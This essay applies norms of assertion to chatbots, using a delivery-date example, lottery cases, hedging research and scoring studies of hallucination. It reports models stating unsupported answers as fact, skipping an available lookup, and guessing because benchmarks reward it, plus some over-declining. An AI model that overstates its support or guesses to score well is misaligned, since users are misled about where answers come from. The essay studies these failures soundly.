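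Plausibility is an especially poor filter for lottery assertions. "Ingrid Brekkestad was born in Norway" sounds right to anyone who recognises the surname as Norwegian, and the model produced the claim from the same association. A user who relies on plausibility will accept the claim about every Brekkestad, including those born elsewhere.

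## Whether a true claim made on odds alone is still improper

On Saturday a customer asks a shop's chatbot when her package will come. The chatbot can't see tracking data, but it has the courier's record, which shows that 995 of every 1,000 packages posted on a Friday arrive the following Tuesday. It answers, "Your package arrives Tuesday," and the package arrives that day.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) uses the sentence as an example of an unjustified assertion by a model that has no tracking data. DeVilling doesn't say how often such packages come on Tuesday, or whether this one did. If we suppose that nearly all of them do and that this one did, the claim is true and very probable, and it is less obvious what is wrong with it.

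### What each norm implies

The truth norm permits the answer, since the package came on Tuesday. The high-probability norm permits it too if the threshold is 0.99, and would still permit it if the package had come on Wednesday.

The belief norm is harder to apply. Pritchard thinks that generative AI can't believe its output. If so, the norm forbids everything a chatbot says, including "Canberra is the capital of Australia." If we instead count high confidence as belief, as Fierro and colleagues do, the norm permits both answers, so it still doesn't distinguish between them.

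For the justification norm, it matters why five packages in a thousand are late. If vans break down or snow closes a road, a late package calls for an explanation, and Smith's account of normic support could permit the claim. But suppose the courier always accepts slightly more packages than its vans can hold, and a computer randomly picks five in every thousand to wait until Wednesday. A delayed package then needs no more explanation than one delivered on time, so Smith's account forbids the claim even though the odds haven't changed.

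The random version is a lottery that the customer entered by ordering something. Most philosophers would say that nobody who relies on the courier's record knows that her package will come on Tuesday. The version with snow and breakdowns is closer to the parked car, whose owner we usually credit with knowing where it is. Suppose, then, that the courier picks at random:

| Norm | If the package comes on Tuesday | If it comes on Wednesday |
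|---|---|---|
| Truth | Permits the answer | Forbids it |
| Belief | Permits it if the model believes it | The same |
| Justification | Permits it if odds alone can justify belief | The same |
| High probability (threshold 0.99) | Permits it | Permits it |
| Knowledge | Forbids it, unless odds alone can give knowledge | Forbids it |

Only the knowledge norm and the stricter kind of justification norm find fault with the true answer about Tuesday while permitting "Canberra".

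### What the customer could complain about

On DeRose's account, people who flatly assert something represent themselves as knowing it. The customer will probably assume the chatbot has looked up her package. That assumption is false even though the package comes on time.

A model can easily avoid giving the impression that it has checked a particular case. In another of DeVilling's examples, a model says that, based on typical shipping times, a package should arrive within three to five business days. DeVilling also calls this answer fabricated, because the model has no access to shipping databases. That seems too harsh. The model gives the basis for its estimate, so the customer can see that nobody has checked on her particular package. If the typical times are right, it is hard to say what the model made up.

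The customer also can't tell the flat answer from a checked one. Suppose another shop's chatbot reads the tracking page, sees that the package is booked on Tuesday's van, and gives its customer the same four words. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that identical texts can deserve different treatment if different processes produced them. The two customers see only the text, so they have to judge the process from its wording. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) found that models' wording is a poor guide. A model's answers to a repeated question can differ, yet the model usually doesn't hedge, or it hedges in ways that don't match how much the answers vary.

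DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it states all 50 answers without hedging, so the reader can't tell which ones to doubt. This problem is serious when 15 answers in 50 are wrong, but less so when five in 1,000 are, because a reader who believes every answer will rarely be misled.

Pritchard's example of the torn-up lottery ticket suggests that acting on a claim can be wrong even if the claim turns out to be true. The package example can illustrate the same point through what she does with the answer, without involving anyone else's property.

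Suppose the package contains the customer's medicine. Her tablets will run out on Tuesday night, and missing a dose could put her in hospital. A pharmacy ten minutes away would give her an emergency supply, but she reads the chatbot's answer and doesn't go. The package comes, and she doesn't miss a dose. Still, avoiding a one in 200 chance of ending up in hospital was worth a ten-minute walk, and she would have gone if the chatbot had given her the figure.

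This is a good reason to criticise the answer, but it doesn't depend on the knowledge norm. Hill and Schechter's rule about relevance gives the same result, because the small chance of a delay matters to what she should do. The criticism also applies only to customers with a lot at stake.

### Why the answer might be fine

Most customers want to know which day to stay at home. With odds of 995 in 1,000, this customer should stay at home on Tuesday whether the chatbot says "arrives" or "will almost certainly arrive". The delivery came that day, and she was there to open the door. If she later learns that the chatbot had no tracking data, she can say that it misled her about where its answer came from. But she asked only when the delivery would arrive, and the chatbot's answer was true.

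She would not have even that complaint if she knew what the chatbot could see. Suppose she had pasted the courier's record into a general-purpose chatbot and asked when to expect her package. She would take "Tuesday" as a conclusion from the record, because the chatbot had nothing else to base it on. The answer still violates the knowledge norm if it counts as an assertion, but it is hard to see whom it has wronged.

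A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that hedging takes almost no effort. "Your package should arrive Tuesday" is one word longer than "Your package arrives Tuesday" and gives no false impression. That is a good reason to prefer the hedged answer, but it doesn't show that the flat one was improper, since we can usually improve on acceptable answers.

However, a chatbot repeats itself more often than a helpful neighbour does. A neighbour who makes this claim once will almost certainly be right. If the chatbot makes it to all 1,000 customers whose packages are in the same batch, exactly five of its answers will be false. The shop can work out that number in advance, but not which five answers they will be.

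Someone who holds a high-probability norm can accept this, since the norm already permits some false claims. But it suggests that we should evaluate the chatbot's practice of answering this way, not just the one answer that happened to be true. DeVilling wants training to penalise overconfident answers even when they are correct. A grader who checks only for truth will reward the model 995 times and penalise it five times for doing the same thing.

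### Lucky answers in Bronder's experiment

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested models on questions where the same unsupported answer could be right or wrong. Each question came with a table of five candidates. In one kind of table, a candidate qualified only if every entry in their row was "yes", and the model had to name the one who qualified or say that the evidence didn't establish an answer.

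In one table, Lucas had three yeses, while Emma had two and a missing entry. The right answer was Lucas if Emma's missing entry was "no", and that nothing was established if it was "yes", because two people would then qualify. Bronder prepared both versions, which looked identical to the model. Under the instructions, a missing entry meant "unknown", not "no", and the model could make one lookup, which would have settled which answer was right. The model wrote in its reasoning that a "yes" for Emma would mean two people qualified. It then left her out because it couldn't confirm her entry, and answered "Lucas" without using the lookup.

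In the first experiment, Qwen3-32B needed the missing entry in 64 cases. It looked the entry up in 41 of them and reported in two that nothing was established. In the other 21 it named someone without support, and 11 of those answers were right by accident and ten were wrong. Marking only the final answers would have given the model 54 out of 64, although only 43 answers had support.

Bronder also tried an automatic check that doesn't use the correct answer. The program fills the gap in the table with each permitted entry in turn. If the right answer depends on which entry is used and the model has named someone anyway, the program fetches the missing entry and prompts the model to answer again. This corrected all 10 wrong answers. The 11 lucky answers stayed the same but now had support. On 32 further questions where the table already contained enough information, every answer stayed correct.

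In a larger experiment with new questions, Qwen gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 attempts. Bronder replayed each of these from the point where Qwen had answered, with three different lookup results. Qwen withdrew all 33 answers when the missing entry counted against them and kept all 33 when the entry supported them. A reply of the same length that contained no information changed none of the answers, so another turn alone wasn't enough to change an answer. The second model, Gemma 4, used the lookup in all 512 attempts and so never gave an unsupported answer.

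Bronder tested only two models, on one workstation, with two kinds of artificial tables, and doesn't claim that the rates apply to chatbots in ordinary use. Even for Qwen, the failure depended partly on chance, since 29 of the 31 questions that produced it did so in only one of two attempts.

The lucky answers also differ from the package claim because nothing in the tables made "no" more likely than "yes". Qwen's unsupported answers were therefore more like guessed birthdays than lottery assertions, and the high-probability norm forbids them too. The case would be like the package claim if we told the model that 995 of every 1,000 missing entries are "no". "Lucas" would then almost always be right, but Bronder's check would still flag it, because a "yes" would change the answer.

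Bronder's check can't settle whether a true claim made on odds alone deserves to be flagged. The check works because the tables are correct by stipulation and have only one gap, but it would be far too strict for most real questions. Even a chatbot that has read the tracking page can't rule out a crash on Tuesday morning.

### Whether chatbots can assert

All five norms are rules for assertion. If chatbots can't assert, "Your package arrives Tuesday" doesn't break any of them.

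Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter's output must have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, and that a model with further training for correctness may meet it but fails the second.

As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, sanctions in this sense require that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but the reports don't harm its interests because it has none. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots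 are conscious or care about anything, so they think complaints don't harm chatbots' interests either.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that current models can assert, but for a moral reason. Almotahari thinks that assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their hearers, which is a kind of respect, and we owe these speakers respect in return. Almotahari thinks we owe models no such respect, so they can't be cooperative speakers.

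Williams and Bayne prefer a position in between, that chatbots do something like what they call the "proto-assertion" of toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today only partly understands her words and has little idea of a reputation to protect, but she is doing more than making noises. Unlike the self-cleaning thermometer, chatbots can defend a claim, withdraw it or switch to telling a story. Experiments also suggest that some models have internal states somewhat like beliefs, which the thermometer lacks.

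*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how well models grasp the rules of assertion. It tested 12 models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models generally treated this as odd to assert. They accepted it much more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment, by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering. So they distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

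When the models rated what a speaker would say, most came closest to the belief norm. By their ratings, someone who had good evidence that a glass walkway was safe, but didn't believe it, could say that it wasn't safe. But their judgments about what a listener should infer often didn't fit their judgments about speakers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that certain sentences are odd, but not a requirement that speakers must meet. This fits the idea that the models partly grasp a norm, though the belief norm would let any speaker who believed the claim about the package make it.

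If chatbots are proto-asserters, we can hold them to our norms as we do children, as Williams and Bayne suggest. But we relax some norms for children more than others. We correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but if a toddler says "Granny's coming Tuesday" only because Granny nearly always comes on Tuesdays, and she does come, we don't usually object. The idea of proto-assertion therefore gives us more reason to object to false answers than to true ones with poor support.

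Another possibility is that the shop asserts things through its chatbot. Williams and Bayne reject this as a general account, because a chatbot usually speaks on nobody's behalf. They accept that an organisation is a clearer candidate for the speaker when it stands behind everything its system says, as a police department might with automated traffic fines. The shop could stand behind its chatbot in the same way. If it does, and it has tracking data that it didn't connect to the chatbot, then it failed to check that data before telling a customer when her package would come, and we can criticise it as we would a careless clerk.

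*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody properly responsible for what they say. It concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

### Judging an answer by its function

DeVilling avoids this dispute by evaluating the output rather than the model's state of mind. People treat "Your package arrives Tuesday" as a justified and reliable claim, and we can ask whether they should without deciding whether the model believes or asserts anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that people assess a model's output by the standards of human conversation even though the model doesn't apply those standards to anyone. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) agrees that we can evaluate the output without holding the model morally responsible.

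DeVilling's own test compares how confident the wording is with how much support the claim has:

Φ = confidence of the wording / support from the evidence

A value near 1 means that the two match, and a much higher value means that the answer is overconfident. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure support, and the result for the package depends on the measure we choose. A flat answer at 0.995 gets a value close to 1 and passes if support means probability, but it fails badly if support means agreement with a retrieved record of this package, because there is no such record. DeVilling also suggests that a humble model would answer flatly whenever its confidence is above 90%. That rule would permit the claim about the package, even though DeVilling gives that claim as an example of an unjustified assertion. So we can criticise an answer without first deciding whether models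 assert, but we still have to decide whether long odds are enough support.

If models don't assert, we can compare them to instruments. Mallory (2023) thinks that chatbots can give us knowledge much as measuring devices do. Instruments can be faulty without breaking any rule of conversation. Suppose a museum keeps a storeroom at 20 degrees, the heating fails on five days in every thousand, and the thermometer is stuck at 20. It is right on the other 995 days, but the curator would still want to replace it, because it is meant to show when the heating has failed. Nobody would mistake a printed sign saying "This room is nearly always at 20 degrees" for a reading, though it would be just as uninformative about today's temperature.

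A chatbot that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" with no tracking data is like the jammed thermometer, while one that says "Packages like yours nearly always arrive on Tuesday" is like the sign. Nobody would resent the thermometer or accuse it of speaking without authority, so whether those criticisms apply to chatbots depends on whether chatbots make assertions. But the curator could fairly blame someone who knew the thermometer had jammed and left it on the wall, even if the room had been at 20 degrees ever since.

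## Answer thresholds and stated odds

The shop's chatbot needs a rule for when to say "Tuesday" and when to say that it doesn't know. Developers mostly teach such rules by scoring answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. Their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develops their 2025 preprint and also explains why models guess so much.

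### Facts that appear once in training

In the first round of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model will produce some false statements even if this text contains none.

Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random errors. We can use a language model to sort the pile by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's errors in writing and in sorting are then related like this:

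error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V/E, the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, is usually small. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never writes a falsehood, but its δ is close to 1, so it isn't a counterexample.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has a one in 365 chance of guessing it. Nobody can count the facts missing from a text, but the number of facts that appear exactly once gives a good estimate of how many are missing. Alan Turing had the same idea about samples in general. If a butterfly collector has caught many of her species only once, there are probably many more she hasn't caught yet.

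Let s be the share of the N training examples that state a fact found in no other example, and let E now be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20 million of 100 million examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, so that s, the share of such examples, is 0.2. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, so at least 18% of what the model writes will be false. The paper also describes a calibrated method that would almost certainly keep the rate below about 20.1%, so the 18% minimum can't be far off.

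The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why a better training method could not avoid this. The birthdays are random, so we can imagine picking the ones missing from the training data after training has finished, and no method could have prepared the model for them.

Capitals appear many times in the training text, so s is about zero for them and we can't use the theorem to estimate how often models get them wrong. In practice, they rarely do. The theorem also doesn't explain invented book and article references, because most real publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest instead that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

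The theorem is about guessed birthdays, not lottery assertions. It assumes every possible answer is equally likely, whereas a surname can make one birthplace far likelier than the rest. If 97% of Brekkestads were born in Norway, a calibrated model that answers "Norway" 97% of the time will be right about 94% of the time for Brekkestads it has never read about. The theorem also covers only the first round of training, and later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

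### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "September 10" when asked for a birthday. On 3,650 such questions, it would score about ten points, while a model that admitted it didn't know would score zero. They reviewed ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for "I don't know", and it gave little.

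They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older o4-mini does better than GPT-5-mini in the ordinary test if only right answers count, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong ones. When the instructions said to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook it on right answers. GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so it had mostly been declining questions that it would have got wrong.

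### From a penalty to a threshold

An "open rubric" puts the marking scheme in the question. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means p is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the correctness threshold, t.

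With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. The model should give an answer that is 95% likely to be right, which earns 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average, but decline if the answer is only 85% likely to be right, since giving it would lose half a point on average (0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5). At exactly 90%, answering and declining score the same on average.

A threshold of t needs a penalty of t/(1 − t), so the penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the preprint mistakenly has 2), and 99 for 0.99. Another version creates the same incentives by giving t points for declining, with no penalty. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they found it easier to understand.

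Exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers, under rules the students know. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the penalty is unstated, no model can be best for every purpose unless it is always right. A model given the penalty can guess when it is low, as in a pub quiz, and decline to answer when it is high, as in a pharmacy. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model how confident it is.

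The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), give the example of a wrong birthday, which usually does no harm but could be harmful in a hospital that uses it to verify a patient's treatment.

### Four models with a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without a method for reducing errors. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. When instructed never to decline, the model picked the better of its two answers.

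The table shows average scores without the method and then with it:

| Model | Ordinary test, no penalty | Model told there is no penalty | Model told errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

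The method reduced every model's errors but also lowered every model's score on the ordinary test, so a developer who looked only at that score would reject the method. With an open rubric, it raised every model's score. Stating the penalty in the question also helped by itself, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 when each error carried a 1-point penalty.

The researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9. Without the error-reducing method, all four models scored below zero at both, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" all 4,326 times. They generally declined more often as the threshold rose, but not enough. A score below zero at a penalty of 9 means more than one wrong answer for every nine right ones. So even when told to answer only if they were more than 90% likely to be right, all four models were right in less than 90% of the answers they gave.

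### Newer models and stated thresholds

Newer models make fewer errors for each right answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists net scores on the company's knowledge test, which in effect applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. A year earlier, the best models scored barely above zero.

A higher penalty would separate these models much more, because Fable 5.1 gets 22 of every 100 questions wrong and Carbon only 4.5. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score 45 and Fable 2. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score 18 and Fable −130. These scores are only calculations, and Fable might decline far more often if it knew about the penalty. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Nature* experiment on these models yet.

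In a follow-up on smaller models, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed how often they declined. Without it, they declined slightly less often at the higher threshold.

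A model may decline often because of how the instructions are worded rather than because it has compared its chance of being right with the threshold. Some of the models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. Even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, the threshold made little difference to whether they gave it.

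Moon had more success applying the threshold outside the model. He asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a more accurate probability, and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when he fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another, the results at 0.75 were worse than declining every question.

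Results from these small models may reveal little about the leading ones, and the four models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold. There is also evidence that a larger model, GPT-4o, uses some internal measure of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the model's confidence predicted when it would decline to answer far better than the question's difficulty did, even when the instructions gave no threshold.

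### The rubric as a high-probability norm

Kalai and colleagues offer the open rubric as a way to test models, not as a theory of assertion. But a model that follows the rubric perfectly also follows a high-probability norm with a threshold of t.

The rubric therefore permits "Your ticket lost" whenever the odds are long enough. In Joan's lottery of a million tickets, she would do better by declining only if the penalty exceeded 999,999. Peter's football scores are right 9,999 times in 10,000, so with a penalty of 99,999, he should not read one aloud, but Joan could still say "Your ticket lost." Philosophers object to probability thresholds in general because of this result.

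More ordinary penalties can also have the same effect. With a penalty of 19, the threshold is 0.95. Saying that Ingrid Brekkestad was born in Norway, based on her surname, then earns 0.4 points on average, while repeating the directory's claim that she was born in Toronto loses about 0.9.

There is still a good case for the rubric. If the penalty reflects how bad a mistake would be for the user, answering above the threshold and declining below it maximizes the user's expected benefit. The shop's chatbot has a 0.995 chance of being right about Tuesday, which is enough if a mistake is at most 199 times as bad as a right answer is good. That chance is more than enough for most customers, but not for the one waiting for her medicine. Hill and Schechter's rule about relevance gives the same result, but it doesn't set a threshold.

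The rubric is also easy to apply, because testers need only the right answers and a count, whereas DeVilling's ratio requires a measure of support that nobody has yet. The rubric also discourages guessed birthdays, which are nearly always false and probably mislead users far more often than lottery assertions do.

Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so somebody has to guess the penalty for a wrong answer.

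### What the rubric rewards

A more basic problem is that the rubric scores an answer the same way whatever kind of support it has. Suppose a test asks where 1,000 different Brekkestads were born, with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. A model that answers "Norway" every time gets 970 right and 30 wrong, and scores 700 points. A model that declines whenever it has only the surname to go on scores zero. Training with this rubric would therefore encourage lottery assertions, and the false ones would always be about the Brekkestads born elsewhere.

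If a chatbot gives ten million answers, each 99% likely to be right, about 100,000 will be false. With a penalty of 9, those answers still score about 9 million points overall, which a defender of the rubric can fairly cite if the penalty is accurate and the errors are independent. But if a million people ask the same question and the system always picks its most likely answer, a 1% risk of error is a 1% risk of misleading all of them at once. A penalty chosen for one user doesn't account for this.

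Long answers raise a similar problem, because whether they pass a threshold depends on whether we grade each claim or the whole answer. If an answer makes 50 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, every claim passes a threshold of 0.9, but the probability that the whole answer is right is only about 0.6. Kalai and colleagues count any response that contains a falsehood as an error, although they say it would be natural to consider how many it contains.

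Language models can be unreliable even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A model that gets a question right 99.9% of the time, independently on each attempt, has only about a 90% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row.

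### Requiring both probability and specific support

We could keep the threshold and add a second condition. A model would then state a claim flatly only if the claim is probable enough and the model has the right kind of evidence about the particular case.

Evidence about the person isn't always enough. Suppose the model has seen a photo of Ingrid Brekkestad at a Norwegian music festival, but would have said "Norway" without it. We also can't tell the model to ignore base rates, because the 90% probability for Toronto depends partly on how few Brekkestads were born there. A better condition is that the model's evidence would probably have led it to a different answer if the claim had been false. This is close to the sensitivity condition that DeRose uses to explain the difference between Joan and Peter.

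With a threshold of 0.9, the combined rule gives these results:

| Claim | Probability | Would a false claim probably have shown up in the evidence? | Threshold alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Over 0.99 | Yes | Permits | Permits |
| Ingrid was born in Toronto (directory) | 0.905 | Yes | Permits | Permits |
| Ingrid was born in Norway (surname) | 0.97 | No | Permits | Forbids |
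| Your ticket lost (odds) | 0.999999 | No | Permits | Forbids |
| A new species of parrot lays eggs | Over 0.99 | No | Permits | Forbids |
| Ingrid's birthday is 14 May (guess) | 0.003 | No | Forbids | Forbids |

The parrot is a problem for the second condition, because the model wouldn't have read about it yet if this species gave birth to live young, but it still seems fine to say that the parrot lays eggs. We could replace that condition with Smith's normic support, since a parrot that didn't lay eggs would need explaining and a winning ticket wouldn't. The combined rule would then be much like a version of Smith's account that he has considered himself, with a minimum probability added. As with Smith's account, it would be hard to decide what needs explaining.

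Testing the second condition is harder than counting right answers, but sometimes possible. Testers can give a model a document with a different birthplace and see whether its answer changes, much as Bronder replayed Qwen's answers with different lookup results. They can also ask about invented people with the same surname. Testing is harder for facts the model has memorised, because nobody can easily remove one fact from its weights.

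The combined rule is still weaker than the knowledge norm. It lets Peter repeat a misprint, and it doesn't prevent errors from adding up. A model that followed it by saying nothing about the 1,000 Brekkestads would also withhold 970 correct answers, though the model doesn't have to stay silent.

### Stating the odds

Joan can say "Your ticket almost certainly lost." She knows how many tickets the organisers sold and that the draw was fair, so she knows this ticket had a one in a million chance of winning. Her hedged statement satisfies the knowledge norm, and it tells her friend nearly everything that "Your ticket lost" would have. If the ticket won, she was still right about the odds.

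The shop's chatbot can do the same, since it has the courier's record. But a model asked about Ingrid Brekkestad may have learned to connect her surname with Norway without ever reading a statistic about it. It could reasonably say that she was probably born there, but if it said "There is a 97% chance", it might be making up the number, in which case the hedge wouldn't help.

The open rubric does not account for hedges, because it marks every response as right, wrong or declined. Kalai and colleagues would like tests that handle expressions such as "I would guess". They also warn that stated probabilities can sound unnatural, as when someone claims to be 1/365 certain of a birthday.

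Developers could score stated probabilities instead. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. If a claim has a probability of 0.97, a model that says "97%" scores 0.0291 on average, while one that says "100%" scores 0.0300. The difference is only 0.0009, and in Joan's lottery it is about a trillionth. Scores like this are useful for teaching calibration, but they barely reward a model for adding "almost certainly" to a lottery proposition.

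### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

Hedges help only if they appear where a model is uncertain. Eikema and colleagues found in 2025 that models' wording often doesn't reflect how much their answers vary. Moon's results suggest that stated numbers can be unreliable too. He asked his small models how likely each answer was to be right, and they nearly always gave very high figures. The models were only about six percentage points more likely to answer a question when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

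He also tried training one of them, OLMo 3 7B, to state better probabilities. After two of three attempts, it gave "29%" for almost every answer. This was closer to its real success rate than its earlier figures, but did not help in deciding which answers to trust. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values.

Models may also lack a firm grasp of words such as "must" and "may". In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) had eight open models choose the right word for short stories, such as one about a toy hidden in a red, green or blue box. The toy "must" be in the blue box if the story rules out red and green, but "may" be there if it rules out only red.

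The four smaller models chose correctly 51% to 72% of the time, not much better than chance for most of them, and the four larger ones 80% to 95% of the time. All eight did better when the answer was "must" than when it was "may". This is worrying for lottery assertions, because "must" rules out possibilities that the evidence leaves open.

In a second experiment, the models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt", and the best model was right 73% of the time. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and larger models did better, which suggests that today's best models would improve on that result.

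### How readers understand hedges

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 expressions, including "almost certain" and "unlikely". In one example, participants read that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, then estimated how likely Maria thought it was. As a group, they ranked the expressions consistently and gave higher numbers to stronger wording, though earlier studies had found that individuals can differ considerably.

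The speakers in these sentences were people, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. But Belem and colleagues also cite experiments in which hedges in a model's answers changed how likely people thought the answers were to be correct.

Words are less useful for very long odds. If Joan's friend takes "almost certainly" to mean 95%, he will think his chance of winning is 50,000 times higher than it is. That hardly matters if he is only curious, but if someone offers to buy the ticket, Joan should give him the number.

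Hedges can also disappear when a model passes a claim on. Belem and colleagues found that seven of the ten models they tested interpreted expressions of uncertainty much as people do, but the models' own knowledge affected their readings more than it affected people's. In June 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two reports that each called a finding "probable". Its headline for the report on human activity and climate change said that scientists "conclude", while its headline for the one linking vaccines to autism used "suggests" and "possible". The vaccine finding is false, so caution was sensible, but readers couldn't tell from either headline how sure the scientists were.

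### Too much hedging

If a model adds "probably" to everything, the word becomes useless. DeVilling's reader couldn't tell which of 50 unhedged answers to doubt, and hedging all 50 wouldn't have helped. Declining too often is also a problem. With the line about abstaining, Moon's models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions.

But a model that uses the combined rule doesn't need to hedge every answer. It can answer "Canberra" without a hedge and hedge only Ingrid's birthplace. Suppose a model gives 900 answers with good evidence about each case, of which 99.9% are right, and 100 answers from base rates, of which 97% are right. We would expect about four errors. If the model hedges only the 100, a reader who checks just those will find about three of the four. If it hedges all 1,000 or none of them, the reader can't tell which answers to check first.

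It helps even more if the model gives its reason. "Probably Norway, going by her surname" is only a few words longer than "Norway", and it shows the reader that a birth record would settle the question. A reader who sees only "97%" can't tell whether it came from a surname or from an excellent directory.

Even a short hedge gets tiresome when someone wants many quick guesses. If a genealogist asks for the birthplaces of 1,000 people named Brekkestad, the model can say once, at the top, that it guessed them from the surname and that about 30 will be wrong, instead of writing "probably" beside each one.
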